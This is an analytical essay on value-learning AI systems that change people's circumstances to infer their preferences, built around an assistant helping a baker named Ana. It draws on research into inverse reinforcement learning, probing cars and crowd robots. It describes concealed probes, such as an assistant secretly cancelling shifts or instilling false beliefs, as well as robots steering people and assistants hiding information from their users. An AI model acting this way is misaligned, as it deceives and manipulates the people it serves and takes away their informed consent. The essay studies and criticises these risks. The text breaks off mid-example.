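# Risks of AI systems that change people's circumstances to learn what they value

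## Why a system that learns values might change someone's circumstances

Value learning is an approach to building AI systems in which the system infers what a person wants from their behaviour or answers, then acts on what it has inferred. Designers use it because hardly anyone can write down everything they want in a form a machine could follow. Such a system, called a value learner, can start by watching the person. But people often have several possible reasons for what they do, and while their situation stays the same, a learner that only watches may never find out which reason is the real one. It can learn more by changing the situation and seeing how the person responds, though the person then has to live with the change regardless of how much the learner finds out.

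The most developed mathematical form of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and searches by trial and error for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. IRL instead starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour a good choice. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of travellers' route preferences. Its developers inferred these preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, without having to ask travellers how they weigh traffic against hills or scenery. The resulting recommendations improved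 global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

IRL usually models the person's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the person can be in, the actions open to them, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Everything except the reward function is the environment, which the learner typically takes as known.

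### Many reward functions fit one behaviour

Suppose Ana works evening shifts at a bakery and an AI assistant helps her manage her week. The assistant has to find out whether she values the shifts for themselves (terminal value) or for what they bring, in this case pay (instrumental value).

Let *v* be what a shift is worth to Ana apart from the money, in euros, and let an evening at home be worth 0. If the bakery pays €60 a shift, she goes to work whenever *v* + 60 is above zero. She goes whether she enjoys the work (*v* = 30) or would much rather be at home if it weren't for the money (*v* = −30). After watching her for a year, the assistant can conclude only that *v* is above −60, which it could have concluded after the first week.

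Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a general form of it. Even with unlimited data on a person's choices in one environment, a learner can recover the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". Take any reward function *r*, pick any number Φ(*s*) for each state *s*, and define

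$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s),$$

where *a* is the action, *s′* the state that follows and γ the discount factor. The new function credits a person with a bonus on entering each state and takes it back on leaving. Over time the credits and debits cancel, apart from a term that depends only on where the person started, so the best course of action stays the same. A modeller can therefore shift credit from Ana's payday back to the shifts that earned it without changing a single prediction about what she will do in her present job.

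Whether this matters depends on what the assistant is for. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform almost as well as the expert it imitates, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. If the assistant only fills in Ana's calendar the way she would have, it doesn't need to work out what she values. It does need to if the bakery closes and it has to choose between finding her a better-paid job in a warehouse and a worse-paid one in another bakery.

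Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that commonly used learners tend to mistake things people value as means for things they value as ends. In their opening example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often; if she is eating them for her health and misses ice cream, it should look for a healthier ice cream. When people compare two short sequences of events, they consider where each one leaves them. A standard method of reward learning assumes that they count only the rewards along the way, so it treats a useful step toward a goal as rewarding in itself.

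Even a small error of this sort can lead to very bad behavior. Marklund and colleagues build an environment with three states: a common state worth 0, an instrumental goal worth −1, and a terminal goal worth a large amount *M*. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent falls back to the common state and typically stays there a long time. The right policy is to pass through the instrumental goal on the way to the terminal one. But if the learned reward function gives the instrumental goal as little as *M*/20, the policy that scores best on it stays at the instrumental goal forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average the environment allows. They designed the example to make the problem obvious, and it depends on the terminal goal being hard to revisit. Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on learned rewards climbed to the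 top of a ladder that led towards a key and stayed there.

### Letting the learner choose the environment

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proposes that the learner should choose the environments in which it observes a person. The paper distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity about the person's reward function. Representational ambiguity arises because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every reward, doesn't change behaviour in any environment. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions would produce different behaviour in some environments, but not in the one being observed.

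Their illustration is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*, sometimes by way of a square *y*. The agent may care only about *x*, or it may also value *y*, though less. Its paths are the same in either case, so they can't show which is true, as with Ana's shifts and pay. The experimenter then moves the walls. In one rebuilt maze, the agent's route shows that it finds *y* rewarding. In another, the agent heads for *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away, which helps narrow down how much it values *y* relative to *x*.

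Moving the walls helps because, as the equation above shows, the bonus for an action depends on which state follows it. A rival reward function that matches the true one in the old maze does so because its bonuses and penalties cancel there. Moving the walls changes which states follow which actions, so the bonuses and penalties generally no longer cancel.

Amin and Singh give a two-stage method for a learner that can impose any transitions. The learner first finds the best and worst states by pairing states and making the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other, which halves the candidates each time. Then, for each remaining state, it offers a choice between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. It repeatedly halves the range of possible values for α until it is close to the point where the agent is indifferent.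 With *d* states and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(*d*/ε), so halving the error takes about one more experiment.

This yields the worth of every state on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The scale has no absolute unit, so it can't be used to tell whether Ana cares more about her shifts than a colleague does about his. No number of experiments can rule out that the person is indifferent to everything, since someone with a constant reward function might do anything. The proof also assumes that the person acts optimally in every new environment and keeps the same reward function throughout, and people don't reliably do either.

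The method is also limited because it assigns rewards only to the states that the modeller has listed. If "at the bakery" is a single state, experiments can show that Ana wants her shifts for reasons besides the pay, but not whether she wants them for the baking or for her coworkers' company. A more detailed model could therefore show that something she seemed to want for its own sake is a means to something else.

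A learner can benefit a great deal from changing someone's environment without having unlimited power over it. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to suppose that a learner could influence the environment arbitrarily, and they also simulated a weaker learner that could only add and remove walls in a 10 × 10 maze, where one square carried a reward of 10 and five others a reward of 1. Even the best single maze left an error of more than 5 in at least one square. After 25 mazes drawn at random, the error fell to about 0.97, and an algorithm that picked each maze for what it was likely to reveal reduced it to about 0.27.

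A follow-up paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), is even closer to Ana's case. It divides a person's reward into a constant part that belongs to the person and a part that comes with the task, which the learner can vary. Ana's *v* is the first part and her pay is the second. Suppose the assistant initially knows only that *v* is between −€100 and €100. It makes her income the same whether she works or not. If she keeps going to the bakery, *v* is above 0, so the assistant next arranges for her to earn €50 more by staying at home. It continues this way, halving the range each time. This is very efficient in theory, but narrowing *v* to a range less than €2 wide still means changing Ana's income seven times.

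If the assistant waits for changes to happen on their own, the guarantees are much weaker. Amin and colleagues show that when the learner cannot choose the tasks, it may never identify the person's reward, and the number of mistakes it makes can grow with the number of states. When the learner can choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs does not depend on the number of states.

Some changes, however, don't help the system learn what someone values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that, in a model where people choose with some randomness, observing the same person in two environments determines the reward function up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grid worlds that have the same features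 but different layouts, where one leaves far more ambiguity about the reward than the other. If Ana's pay rises from €60 to €70, the assistant learns nothing new about *v*, because both versions of Ana keep working.

### What the assistant could learn about Ana

Real people are less consistent than the agents in these proofs, so the assistant has to work with probabilities. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 that Ana values her work for itself. She would go to work for the pay in any case, so both hypotheses predict equally well that she goes, and the probability stays at 0.5 however long the assistant watches her.

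Now suppose that the pay arrives without the shifts: she gets the same money whether or not she turns up. Assume that she keeps working with probability 0.9 if she values the work, and with probability 0.2 if she does not (out of habit, say, or because she has promised to cover for someone). If she continues, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{values the work} \mid \text{continues}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82,$$

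and if she stops,

$$P(\text{values the work} \mid \text{stops}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.11.$$

The assistant has learned something from one change in Ana's circumstances that it could not learn from a year of observing her. But this conclusion depends heavily on invented numbers. If Ana suspects that the free money will soon dry up, she may keep her job for safety even though she dislikes it. If the probability that she keeps working despite disliking her job is raised from 0.2 to 0.6 to allow for that, then seeing her keep working raises the assistant's probability that she likes it only from 0.5 to 0.6.

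The assistant has at least five ways to look for this kind of evidence. In order of how far they intrude on her:

1. It can ask her.
2. It can wait for her pay to change by itself, for instance because the bakery goes over to fixed monthly salaries.
3. It can offer her the money openly, with no obligation to work, and see whether she keeps her shifts.
4. It can cancel her shifts quietly and see whether she tries to get them back.
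5. It can make her falsely believe that the pay has ended and see whether she still turns up.

More intrusive options are not necessarily more informative. If the assistant cancels Ana's shifts and her pay stops, she has a reason to want them back under either hypothesis, so the assistant learns little unless it also replaces the money. Making her falsely believe that the job no longer pays has a similar flaw, because she may quit even if she loves baking, since she needs to pay rent. The open offer avoids both problems, but only if she believes that the money will keep coming.

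### What counts as a probe

A probe is a change that a value learner makes to a person's circumstances, or to what the person sees of them, to learn from the response. The open offer, the cancelled shifts and the false belief are all probes. Asking Ana changes neither, so it is not a probe, and nor is waiting for her pay to change. The cancelled shifts and the false belief are also concealed probes, in which the learner hides the probe's existence or purpose from the person or shows them a false situation.

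Researchers in IRL already distinguish probes from questions, though they use other terms. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) contrasts its approach with earlier work in which the learner asks an expert to demonstrate what to do in a particular state. The learner in this paper cannot ask, so it picks a maze for the expert to walk through. In a fixed maze with three goals, the expert would keep going to the nearest, and the learner would never find the others. The distinction is less clear when a question tells the person something new. "Would you still go in if the bakery stopped paying for evenings?" is a question if the assistant wants Ana's opinion. But if the assistant asks it to make her worry about her pay, and then watches whether she looks for other work, the question is a probe, because the assistant has changed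 what she sees of her circumstances and is studying her reaction.

Ordinary help often reveals something about what a person values. The assistant might find Ana a housing grant because she asked for help with the rent, and then notice that she gives up two shifts a week. A reasonable test of whether this was help or a probe is whether the assistant would have done the same thing if it had nothing to learn from her response. The test is harder to apply when two forms of help are equally good for her. Suppose she could take the grant as a monthly payment or a rent reduction, and the assistant picks the monthly payment because it will reveal more about why she works. The grant is still help, but choosing its form for that reason is a mild probe. It would no longer be mild if the more informative form were slightly worse for her.

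Manipulation and probing have different aims. A manipulator tries to bring about a particular result, such as Ana leaving the bakery, by going around her judgement with pressure or false beliefs, while a prober tries to find out what she will do. Giving Ana the false belief that the pay has ended is still a probe by the definition above, but it uses a manipulator's methods, because the assistant is steering her conduct through a belief it knows to be untrue. The assistant may have no preference about whether she stays or goes, but she has still made her decisions on false information. Because a change can be both a probe and manipulative, calling it a probe does not show whether it is acceptable.

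Changing someone's circumstances to learn what they value can make them the subject of an experiment they never agreed to, deceive them, or cause irreversible harm. It can also alter the preference it was meant to measure, and some learning systems have an incentive to alter it.

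## How a learner chooses a probe, and which costs it leaves out

The assistant has to decide what to change in Ana's life. Researchers have built several methods for choosing a change, and all of them start from how much it is likely to reveal about what the person values. The methods differ in how they measure this and in how much of the burden on the person they count.

### Information and what it is worth

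Expected information gain measures how far a probe is likely to reduce the learner's uncertainty. The learner holds a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis θ about what the person values. The uncertainty in that belief is its entropy,

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta),$$

which is 0 when the learner is certain and 1 bit when it finds two hypotheses equally likely. After a probe *a* and a response *o*, the learner moves to a new belief $b_{a,o}$. The expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

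$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = H(b) - \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[H(b_{a,o})\big].$$

In the earlier probe, Ana gets her pay whether or not she turns up. The assistant starts at even odds, so its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1 bit. It expects her to continue with probability 0.55, which would leave 0.68 bits, and to stop with probability 0.45, which would leave 0.50 bits. On average about 0.60 bits remain, so the expected information gain is 0.40 bits.

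That figure doesn't tell the assistant whether the probe is worth making. Decision theory has a separate quantity for this, the value of information, which is the amount by which the answer improves the learner's later decision. If *U*(*d*, θ) is how good decision *d* is for the person when θ is true, then

$$\mathrm{VOI}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{d}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b_{a,o}}U(d,\theta)\Big] - \max_{d}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\,U(d,\theta).$$

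Suppose the bakery is about to close and the assistant must find Ana either another bakery job or a better-paid one in a warehouse. The right choice is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0. Without a probe, the assistant is right half the time, for an expected value of 5. With the probe, it picks the bakery if she keeps working and the warehouse if she stops. It is then right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85, for an expected value of 8.5. The information is worth 3.5, so the probe is worthwhile if Ana loses less than that from it.

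A probe can have a positive information gain and still be worthless. If the assistant is already 95 per cent sure that Ana values the work, seeing her stop would only lower that to 70 per cent, and it would still recommend the bakery. The value of information is therefore zero, although the expected information gain is about 0.09 bits. A learner that only maximises information would disturb Ana even though the result couldn't change its recommendation.

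### Choosing the environment where the learner would do worst

Kleine Buening and colleagues make a similar objection to entropy: a learner that chases uncertainty may spend its budget on situations that never matter to anyone's best course of action. Their method, which picks mazes for an expert to walk through, scores each maze by regret instead. For a reward function *R*, an environment *T* and a policy π (a rule for choosing actions), let $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ be the total reward that π can expect and $V^{*}_{R,T}$ the most that any policy could. The learner looks for the environment in which even its safest policy would fall furthest short, averaged over the reward functions it still considers possible:

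$$\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim b}\big[V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big].$$

In each round, the learner draws a sample of reward functions from its current belief, finds the environment with the highest score, watches the expert act there and updates the belief. The update assumes that the expert is more likely to take better actions but won't always do so. In a maze test with three goals and lava to avoid, the learner found every goal and every strip of lava after three mazes with two demonstrations each. A learner that placed obstacles at random did not find all the goals, and some of its mazes had no solution, so the expert's effort in those mazes taught the learner nothing.

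Careful selection doesn't always help this much. The same paper tests an approximate version on simulated control tasks, scored so that 100 is expert performance and 0 is random behaviour. In a continuous maze with unfamiliar walls, the learner that designed its environments scored 71, while one that drew them at random scored 53. Random selection scored slightly higher with a hopping robot (56 against 52) and a running one (40 against 35), though both differences were within the margin of error.

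Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the number of demonstrations because human input is expensive, and they allow for the labour of building new environments. But the score leaves out what the expert goes through inside an environment, because regret measures only what the learner would lose by acting on a poor estimate.

The gap is easy to see with Ana. Suppose a shift is worth either €30 or −€30 to her apart from the pay, with equal probability. If she receives €60 whether or not she works, an assistant that had to choose for her would be wrong half the time, and each mistake would cost €30. The score is €15 a shift. Now suppose that she receives nothing whether or not she works. The difference between working and staying at home is exactly what it was before, so the score is again €15. The method is indifferent between the two probes, although one of them takes €60 a shift from her. (A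 real Ana would need to find other paid work, which would muddy the answer, but the score would not register the lost income itself.)

The regret rule protects the expert from impossible tasks, but not from burdensome ones. In an environment where nobody can do well, the best policy is hardly better than any other, so the regret is close to zero and the learner has no reason to choose that environment.

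### Cars that test other drivers

A learner that has a job to do while it learns must weigh information against the job. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner for an autonomous car that does this. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, a summary of work she and her collaborators had done, gives the rule by which the car picks its next movements $u_R$:

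$$u_R^{*} = \arg\max_{u_R}\; R_R\big(u_R,\,u_H^{*}(u_R;\hat\theta)\big) + \lambda\big(H(b) - \mathbb{E}[H(b')]\big).$$

Here $R_R$ is the car's reward, $u_H^{*}$ is the human driver's predicted reaction given the car's current best guess $\hat\theta$ about that driver, and *b′* is the car's belief after the reaction. The final bracketed term is the expected information gain, and λ sets how much reward the car will give up for it.

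The planner starts with a set of driving styles, which the researchers obtained by sorting drivers into clusters. Each style has a reward function, with weights on features such as those that make a driver attentive or distracted. The car predicts how a driver of each style would respond to each possible manoeuvre. It favours manoeuvres that drivers of different styles would respond to differently, then observes the response and updates its belief about the driver's style. This produced tests that nobody had programmed. The car edged towards another driver's lane, since an attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would carry on. At a four-way stop, it inched into the intersection. In simulation and in a user study, the probing car estimated drivers' styles significantly better than one that only watched.

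The λ term is a shortcut. Dragan notes that a car would find the best trade-off between using what it knows and learning more if it could solve the whole planning problem, with the driver's style as a hidden part of the situation. Information would then count only for the better decisions it led to. This is far too hard to compute with continuous movements, so the car gets a bonus for information instead. The bonus per bit is fixed, however much or little the information improves decisions. For Ana's assistant to value the first probe above at 3.5, λ would have to be about 8.8 per bit. With the same λ, an assistant that was already 95 per cent sure would accept a loss of about 0.8 for a probe worth nothing.

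The rule leaves out the other driver's interests. Dragan is explicit that the car shares its passenger's objective and not those of other drivers. The car models what the other driver wants, but only to predict how that driver will react. If the driver brakes hard and gets a fright, this affects the car's choice only if it lowers the car's own reward, for example by making a collision more likely. This would be fairly easy to improve. A car that can estimate the other driver's reward function well enough to predict braking can also estimate how much braking lowers that driver's reward, and its designers could have it subtract that amount from its own.

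Refusing to probe can hurt the other driver too. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulation in which a car that only observed formed an increasingly confident estimate that a human driver wanted to go no faster than 19.86 metres per second, roughly the car's own speed, because it had never done anything to bring out a different response. A car that probed found that the driver wanted to go faster and helped them merge into the inner lane, and their speed rose by 20 per cent. The driver benefited from the test in this case, but the designers had also set a cutoff speed above which the car would move drivers into that lane, and one of its manoeuvres was to brake and block the human's car until the driver merged. Braking can be used to control drivers as well as to learn what they want.

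### Probing a crowd

When there are several people to learn about, the learner also chooses whom to probe. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the driving work to a robot that moves among many people. The robot estimates personalities rather than values, but it follows the same rule. It adds up its expected information gain over everyone it can see, and balances the total against avoiding collisions and getting around. It has little left to learn from people it already knows well, so it favors those it knows least about, and strangers bear most of the burden.

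In a simulated ring-shaped corridor with one person, this robot had 2,029 close encounters, compared with 82 for a robot without the information term. Its prediction error was about half as large (1.67 compared with 3.46). With 100 people in the corridor, the errors were closer, at 1.85 with the information term and 2.13 without it, because a dense crowd produces so many encounters by itself that the robot gains little by creating more.

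The calculation about Ana that gave 3.5 compared a probe with learning nothing, but it should have compared the probe with what the assistant would have learned anyway. If the bakery will move its staff to fixed salaries next month, a probe today is worth only what the assistant gains by knowing a month earlier.

Ji and colleagues recognise that people may dislike the robot's attention, so they adjust the weights until it is less forward. In their first user study, 20 people steered a dot through a crowd of other dots, one of which was the robot. Afterwards, 80 per cent said that no other dot had behaved unacceptably. The researchers treat this as proof that the method keeps people comfortable. That conclusion is far too strong, because four of the 20 did not give that answer, the robot had been made less forward for the study, and being approached by a dot on a screen is very different from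 being approached by a machine in a corridor.

### Steering someone to a revealing choice

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for moments at which a person's next action will give away their goal. They call these critical decision points. The robot has a list of goals the person might have and, for each goal *g*, a collection of ways to pursue it. Averaging over these gives $\bar\pi_g$, the probability of each next action if *g* is the goal. For a state *s* and a history *h* of what has happened so far, the robot adds up how much the goals disagree:

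$$M(s,h) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot\mid s,h),\;\bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot\mid s,h)\big),$$

where *D* measures the distance between two probability distributions. A state is a critical decision point if *M* exceeds a chosen threshold.

The main test is set in a kitchen, where a person and a robot take turns preparing a meal. Only the person knows which of 30 recipes they are making. On each turn, the robot looks four moves ahead, considering the five most likely actions at each step. It favours sequences in which its own moves would suit many recipes and the moves that follow would sharply change its estimate of which recipe it is. It then makes one move, watches the person's response and plans again.

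The robot therefore does the tasks that fit any of the person's possible goals and leaves them the tasks that reveal which goal they have. For example, if the ingredients on the counter could make either a salad or a stew, the robot fetches whatever is still missing. The person then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, and the robot can infer from this which dish they are making.

A recipe took 18.7 steps on average in the simulation. The table shows how many extra steps the two partners needed with each method, and how many they needed in two case studies with a physical robot.

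| Method | Simulation, average | Kale and tomato smoothie | Nut and chocolate parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision points, using the history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain with a task term | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

Bayesian Delegation updates its belief from what the person does and helps with the likeliest meal, without trying to steer the person. It often committed early to a wrong guess. The information-gain method, adapted from the driving planner, was also rewarded for actions that fitted the likeliest meal, so its 7.02 steps don't measure the effect of seeking information alone. It took specific actions too soon, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie. The comparison therefore mostly shows that a learner does better if its probes remain useful when its guess is wrong.

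The method is considerate in that it almost eliminates extra steps for the person, but it doesn't count other burdens. Someone who hasn't yet decided between salad and stew might like to leave the kale until last, but the robot arranges for that choice to come early. The model can't represent the burden of choosing early because it assumes that people have a fixed goal from the start, act rationally and make no mistakes. The simulated cooks met those assumptions by design, and in the physical case studies one of the researchers played the human. The results therefore can't show how an ordinary cook would react to being steered.

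Ghose and colleagues argue that asking many follow-up questions would burden people, but they don't weigh this against the burden of being steered. They also don't discuss whether the robot should disclose what it is doing or get the cook's consent. That omission matters little in a kitchen but more in their second test, a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot uses a similar planner against the person. The robot shows itself so that the hider flees towards a decision point, then keeps out of sight to see which way they go. When a researcher controlled the hider, the robot caught them in 27 time steps on average. Searching at random took 39 steps longer, and chasing the hider whenever they were visible took 24 steps longer.

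The hider loses because of what the probe revealed, while the cook gets dinner sooner. The part of the planner that assigns value to information works in much the same way in both cases. Whether a probe helps the person depends on the rest of the objective and on how the robot uses what it learns.

### When other people gain from the answer

What the assistant learns from Ana may also help it serve other people. Suppose her response were equally informative about 1,000 other bakery workers who face the same decision. Each of them would gain 3.5, so the same calculation would justify a loss to Ana of 3,500, which is 350 times what she stands to lose if the assistant finds her the wrong job.

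People differ, so the assistant would rarely learn that much about a thousand others from one person's response. But weaker evidence about more people can add up to the same gain. If Ana's response raised the chance of a right decision from 0.50 to only 0.51 for each of 35,000 people, the total gain would again be 3,500.

One proposal is to build a learner with the same objective as Ana. In an assistance game, a human and an AI share one reward function, which only the human knows. An assistant of this kind would refuse any probe that harmed Ana more than it benefited her, by her own standards. Dragan argues that a robot that exists to help someone should pursue what that person wants and stay uncertain about what that is. She also reports that a robot has a positive incentive to obey an order to switch off if it treats the order as evidence about its true objective. By the same logic, the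 assistant would have a reason to stop a probe if Ana objected to it.

This argument has merit, but it holds only if the learner starts with sound beliefs, its reward function can represent the probe's costs, and the benefits go to the person it probes.

**Sound beliefs.** The assistant weighs harms and benefits using its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose it assumes that Ana would keep working with probability 0.2 if she disliked the job, but the true figure is 0.6 because she doubts that the free money will last. It expects the probe to be worth 3.5. It will actually make the right decision with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, so the probe is worth only 1.5. If the probe itself lowers her reward by 3, the assistant goes ahead and leaves her worse off by 1.5 on average, even though it shares her reward function exactly.

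The best defence of probing is that leaving Ana alone also relies on the assistant's beliefs. The simulated car that only watched the other driver ended up confident and wrong. A learner that considers a wide range of possibilities can also begin with small changes and correct itself before trying larger ones. This is a good reason to prefer small probes, but it assumes that the learner will discover its errors. When Ji and colleagues tested their robot on simulated people who followed a different model of behaviour from the one it had learned, it could still tell the groups apart, but it judged ordinary people to be overly aggressive. A robot without access to the true answers would have had no easy way to detect this mistake. Starting small also doesn't help if even a small probe can do permanent damage.

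A reward function can include only what its designers have described. In the driving work, it is a set of weights on chosen features of the driver's state and actions. If those features are speed, lane position and distance from other cars, no setting of the weights can make a fright count as a loss.

Nothing in the mathematics limits the shared reward function to such things. Designers could describe outcomes in enough detail to include whether the assistant told Ana what it was doing, and let it learn how much she minds not being told. Dragan also reports that a robot can avoid some harmful side effects even when it cannot directly observe an important feature, such as dangerous terrain. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice somebody has to think of including whether Ana was told, and the assistant then has to learn how much that matters to her. It can't learn this by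 watching her reaction to a probe she doesn't know about, so it would have to ask her beforehand how she feels about such probes.

When a self-driving car probes the driver in the next lane, that driver has to brake, but the car's passenger benefits from what the car learns. Giving the car the passenger's reward function does not protect the other driver.

The obvious remedy is a learner that counts everyone's rewards. Its best defence is that the costs and benefits even out over time. A driver who has to brake for one car's test today may benefit tomorrow from another car that reads them correctly. Cars that treat people as moving obstacles can get stuck at four-way stops, which delays anyone waiting behind them. For small costs that fall on everyone about equally, this seems fair to me, and most drivers would probably accept it.

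A learner that adds up everyone's rewards counts Ana's losses in full but still runs a probe that makes her lose 3,499. A learner that shares only Ana's reward function would accept a loss to her of at most 3.5, but it would also ignore the thousand people who could benefit from a probe that made her lose slightly more.

A compromise is to choose probes by their total benefit but require that nobody who undergoes one ends up worse off on balance. If Ana loses 20 from a probe and gains 3.5, she is worse off by 16.5. The thousand others, who each gain 3.5, could make up the difference by giving her less than 0.02 each. Such compensation works for lost pay or wasted time, but not for losses that no payment can make good. It also requires a reliable estimate of Ana's loss, which is hard to get if she never learns that the probe took place.

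## Probes that hide what the learner is doing

A learner can have a good reason to keep a probe secret. People who know their choices are being studied may choose differently, and those choices may not show what they want. If Ana's assistant openly offers her the same pay whether or not she works, and she knows it is waiting to see what she does, she may choose partly to influence what it concludes about her.

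### When people know what the learner is looking for

Dragan separates two things that a person in this position might be doing. An expert who is simply getting on with a task chooses the actions that earn the most reward, given her true reward parameters θ\*. A teacher chooses the actions that make the robot most likely to infer those parameters. Leaving out the starting position and the robot's own movements, the two rules are

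$$u_H^{\text{expert}} = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_H;\theta^*), \qquad u_H^{\text{teacher}} = \arg\max_{u_H} P(\theta^* \mid u_H).$$

A gymnastics coach follows the second rule when she simplifies and exaggerates a movement in a way she never would at the Olympics. A robot that assumes she is competing may misread her.

Secrecy doesn't always help the learner. In Dragan's example, a small world has two places with high rewards. An expert goes straight to the nearer one, so the robot has trouble inferring that the other exists. Someone who is trying to teach the robot visits both, and it infers the right reward function. A robot that watched in secret would have seen the expert's less informative demonstration.

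The same is true of Ana. The earlier probe was worth 3.5 to her, assuming she would keep working with probability 0.9 if she valued the work and 0.2 if she didn't. If she knows about the probe and wants to teach the assistant, those probabilities might become 0.98 and 0.05, which raises the value to 4.65. But if she dislikes the work and wants to look hard-working, she might keep going with probability 0.7 instead of 0.2, which lowers the value to 1. Secrecy therefore helps the assistant only if it expects her to misrepresent what she values.

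In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which 750 people listened to songs on a custom music player. The researchers told half of them that they would get personalised recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's music preferences. After a warm-up session, each person read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learns. The researchers controlled the recommendations, so these could not explain any difference in behaviour.

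People who read that the algorithm mainly attends to "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it mainly attends to listening time. This may be only because the description drew attention to the buttons. There is stronger evidence of adaptation in the comparison between the two halves, where people who expected recommendations behaved differently on almost every measure. In a later survey, nearly half of the participants said they adapt their behaviour to algorithms in ordinary life. Some said they skip songs they like to avoid getting too many similar ones.

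People may also change their behaviour to please whoever is studying them. Psychologists call the cues that prompt this demand characteristics, and the resulting changes demand effects. The evidence for these effects is weaker than their reputation suggests. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts that Mummolo and Peterson (2019) varied how much they told survey subjects about the researchers' aims and hypotheses, and found little difference in the results. That test had more than 12,000 participants, according to *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026). Cen and colleagues also argue that a wish to please the experimenters was not the main reason for their own findings.

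The best argument for concealment is therefore that people who know about a probe may respond out of self-interest. A survey respondent usually has nothing to gain from a particular answer, while Ana may get a different job depending on what the assistant concludes. But even if one probe is hidden, she still knows that the assistant learns from her. Many of the listeners were already adjusting their behaviour on commercial platforms. If Ana suspects hidden tests, she may start to perform all the time, which would make her ordinary behaviour less informative too.

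### An assistant that shares the person's goals

A manipulative system has obvious reasons to hide things from people. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants would ever do so.

In their model, the partially observable assistance game, the human and the assistant may each see only part of the situation. At each step both choose an action, the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^A)$, and both receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$. Only the human knows the reward parameter $\theta$. Each then receives an observation, and the probability of each pair of observations depends on the new state and both actions. The assistant can therefore affect what the human sees as well as what happens. An optimal policy pair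 is a rule for the human and a rule for the assistant that together earn the highest expected reward.

An assistant's action is observation-interfering if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if a person could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state, but not the reverse. For example, a full list is more informative than a shortened copy, because a person can make the copy by crossing out items but can't recover the full list from the copy.

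Even a perfectly loyal assistant sometimes has to interfere. Suppose an engineer asks for a list of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which of them will work with her other software. If it can't tell her, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list, and each deletion takes information away. But if she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because every version still on it will work. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere in this broader sense.

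### A false choice between two machines

In that example, the assistant hides things to tell the engineer something. Emmons and colleagues also describe a case in which the assistant hides things to learn from her, and that case is a concealed probe.

An engineer has to choose between two machines on a computing cluster to run a job. Some of the cluster's machines run jobs on graphics processors (GPUs) and others on ordinary processors (CPUs) made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD. The assistant knows neither preference, and later it will have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

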